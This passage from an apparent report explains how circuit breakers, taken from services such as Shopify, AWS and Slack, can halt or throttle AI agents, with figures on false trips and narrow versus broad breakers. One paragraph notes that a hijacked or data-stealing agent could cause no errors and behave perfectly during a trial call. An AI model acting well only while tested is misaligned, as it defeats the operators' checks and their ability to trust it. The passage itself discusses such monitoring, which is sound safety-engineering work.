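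Developers have adapted the design for agents. *HiveMind* (2026), which manages many agents sharing the same AI service, opens its breaker when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed. It then rejects requests for 10 seconds, telling callers when to try again, before letting one through as a test. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gives each tool its own breaker and sends work to other tools while one is open. After a successful test, it increases the tool's share of the work over several more successes.

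Trial calls work better for agents whose tools are failing than for agents that may be dangerous. A breaker counts errors, and an agent that steals data may not cause any. A hijacked agent could also behave perfectly during the trial. If an agent may be dangerous, the operator should choose a trial task that can do no damage, such as reading a file, and treat success as weak evidence that the agent is safe.

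Software breakers also trip falsely. In an example from the e-commerce company Shopify, 0.1% of calls to a healthy service time out and the breaker opens after three timeouts. Shopify puts the chance of a false trip at one in a billion (0.001³), which is correct only if the timeouts are independent. A brief network fault can delay three calls together, so the real rate is probably much higher.

Lowering the error threshold makes false trips more likely, and lengthening the wait before the trial call makes each one last longer. Shopify calculates the extra capacity a program needs when all 42 of its data stores are down. With a wait of 2 seconds and a trial call that times out after 0.25 seconds, the program needs 263% more capacity. With a wait of 30 seconds and a timeout of 0.05 seconds, it needs only 4% more. The second settings are much better in a real outage, but they make a false trip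 last at least 30 seconds instead of 2.

Requiring several successful trials makes a breaker less likely to close too soon. If a service is still failing 90% of the time, a single trial has a 10% chance of succeeding and closing the breaker, but three trials have a 0.1% chance of all succeeding. Platforms could use the same rule after halting an agent, though the extra trials delay its return if the halt was false.

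The most serious false trips come from breakers that cover too much. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, imagines a database that stores names beginning with A to H on one machine and the rest on two others. A conference for people called Aaron overloads the first machine. Opening the breaker also cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose machines are working, but leaving it closed helps no one. He concludes that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones.

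*Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in a simplified example based on the food-delivery company DoorDash. If a bug affects only the cancellation of payments, a breaker shared by all payment functions also stops customers from placing new orders. The paper proposes giving each function its own breaker, though this requires some repetitive code. An agent platform could likewise halt payments to one supplier instead of all payments.

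Narrower breakers take longer to react because each one monitors fewer calls. HiveMind's rule needs 20 requests before it can act, which would take 10 hours on a tool that agents use twice an hour. An operator who lowered the requirement to three requests would get more false trips. This is less of a problem for market regulators, because a heavily traded fund produces enough prices to judge it on its own.

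A stop can also postpone work instead of rejecting it. The messaging company Slack built breakers into the system that coordinates its software testing and releases, and these can either postpone requests or drop them. An agent partway through a long task can usually recover much more easily from a postponed step than from a refused one.

*Maat* (2026), a system that checks the work agents hand to one another, provides some early evidence on false trips in agent workflows. In tests, its circuit breaker never tripped on a healthy workflow and always tripped on an agent built to keep failing. Stopping the failing agent cut costs by about 37%. The paper describes these as narrow tests of the mechanism. They also covered the two cases that are easiest to tell apart, so they provide little evidence about an agent that fails one task in five, where false trips are much more likely.
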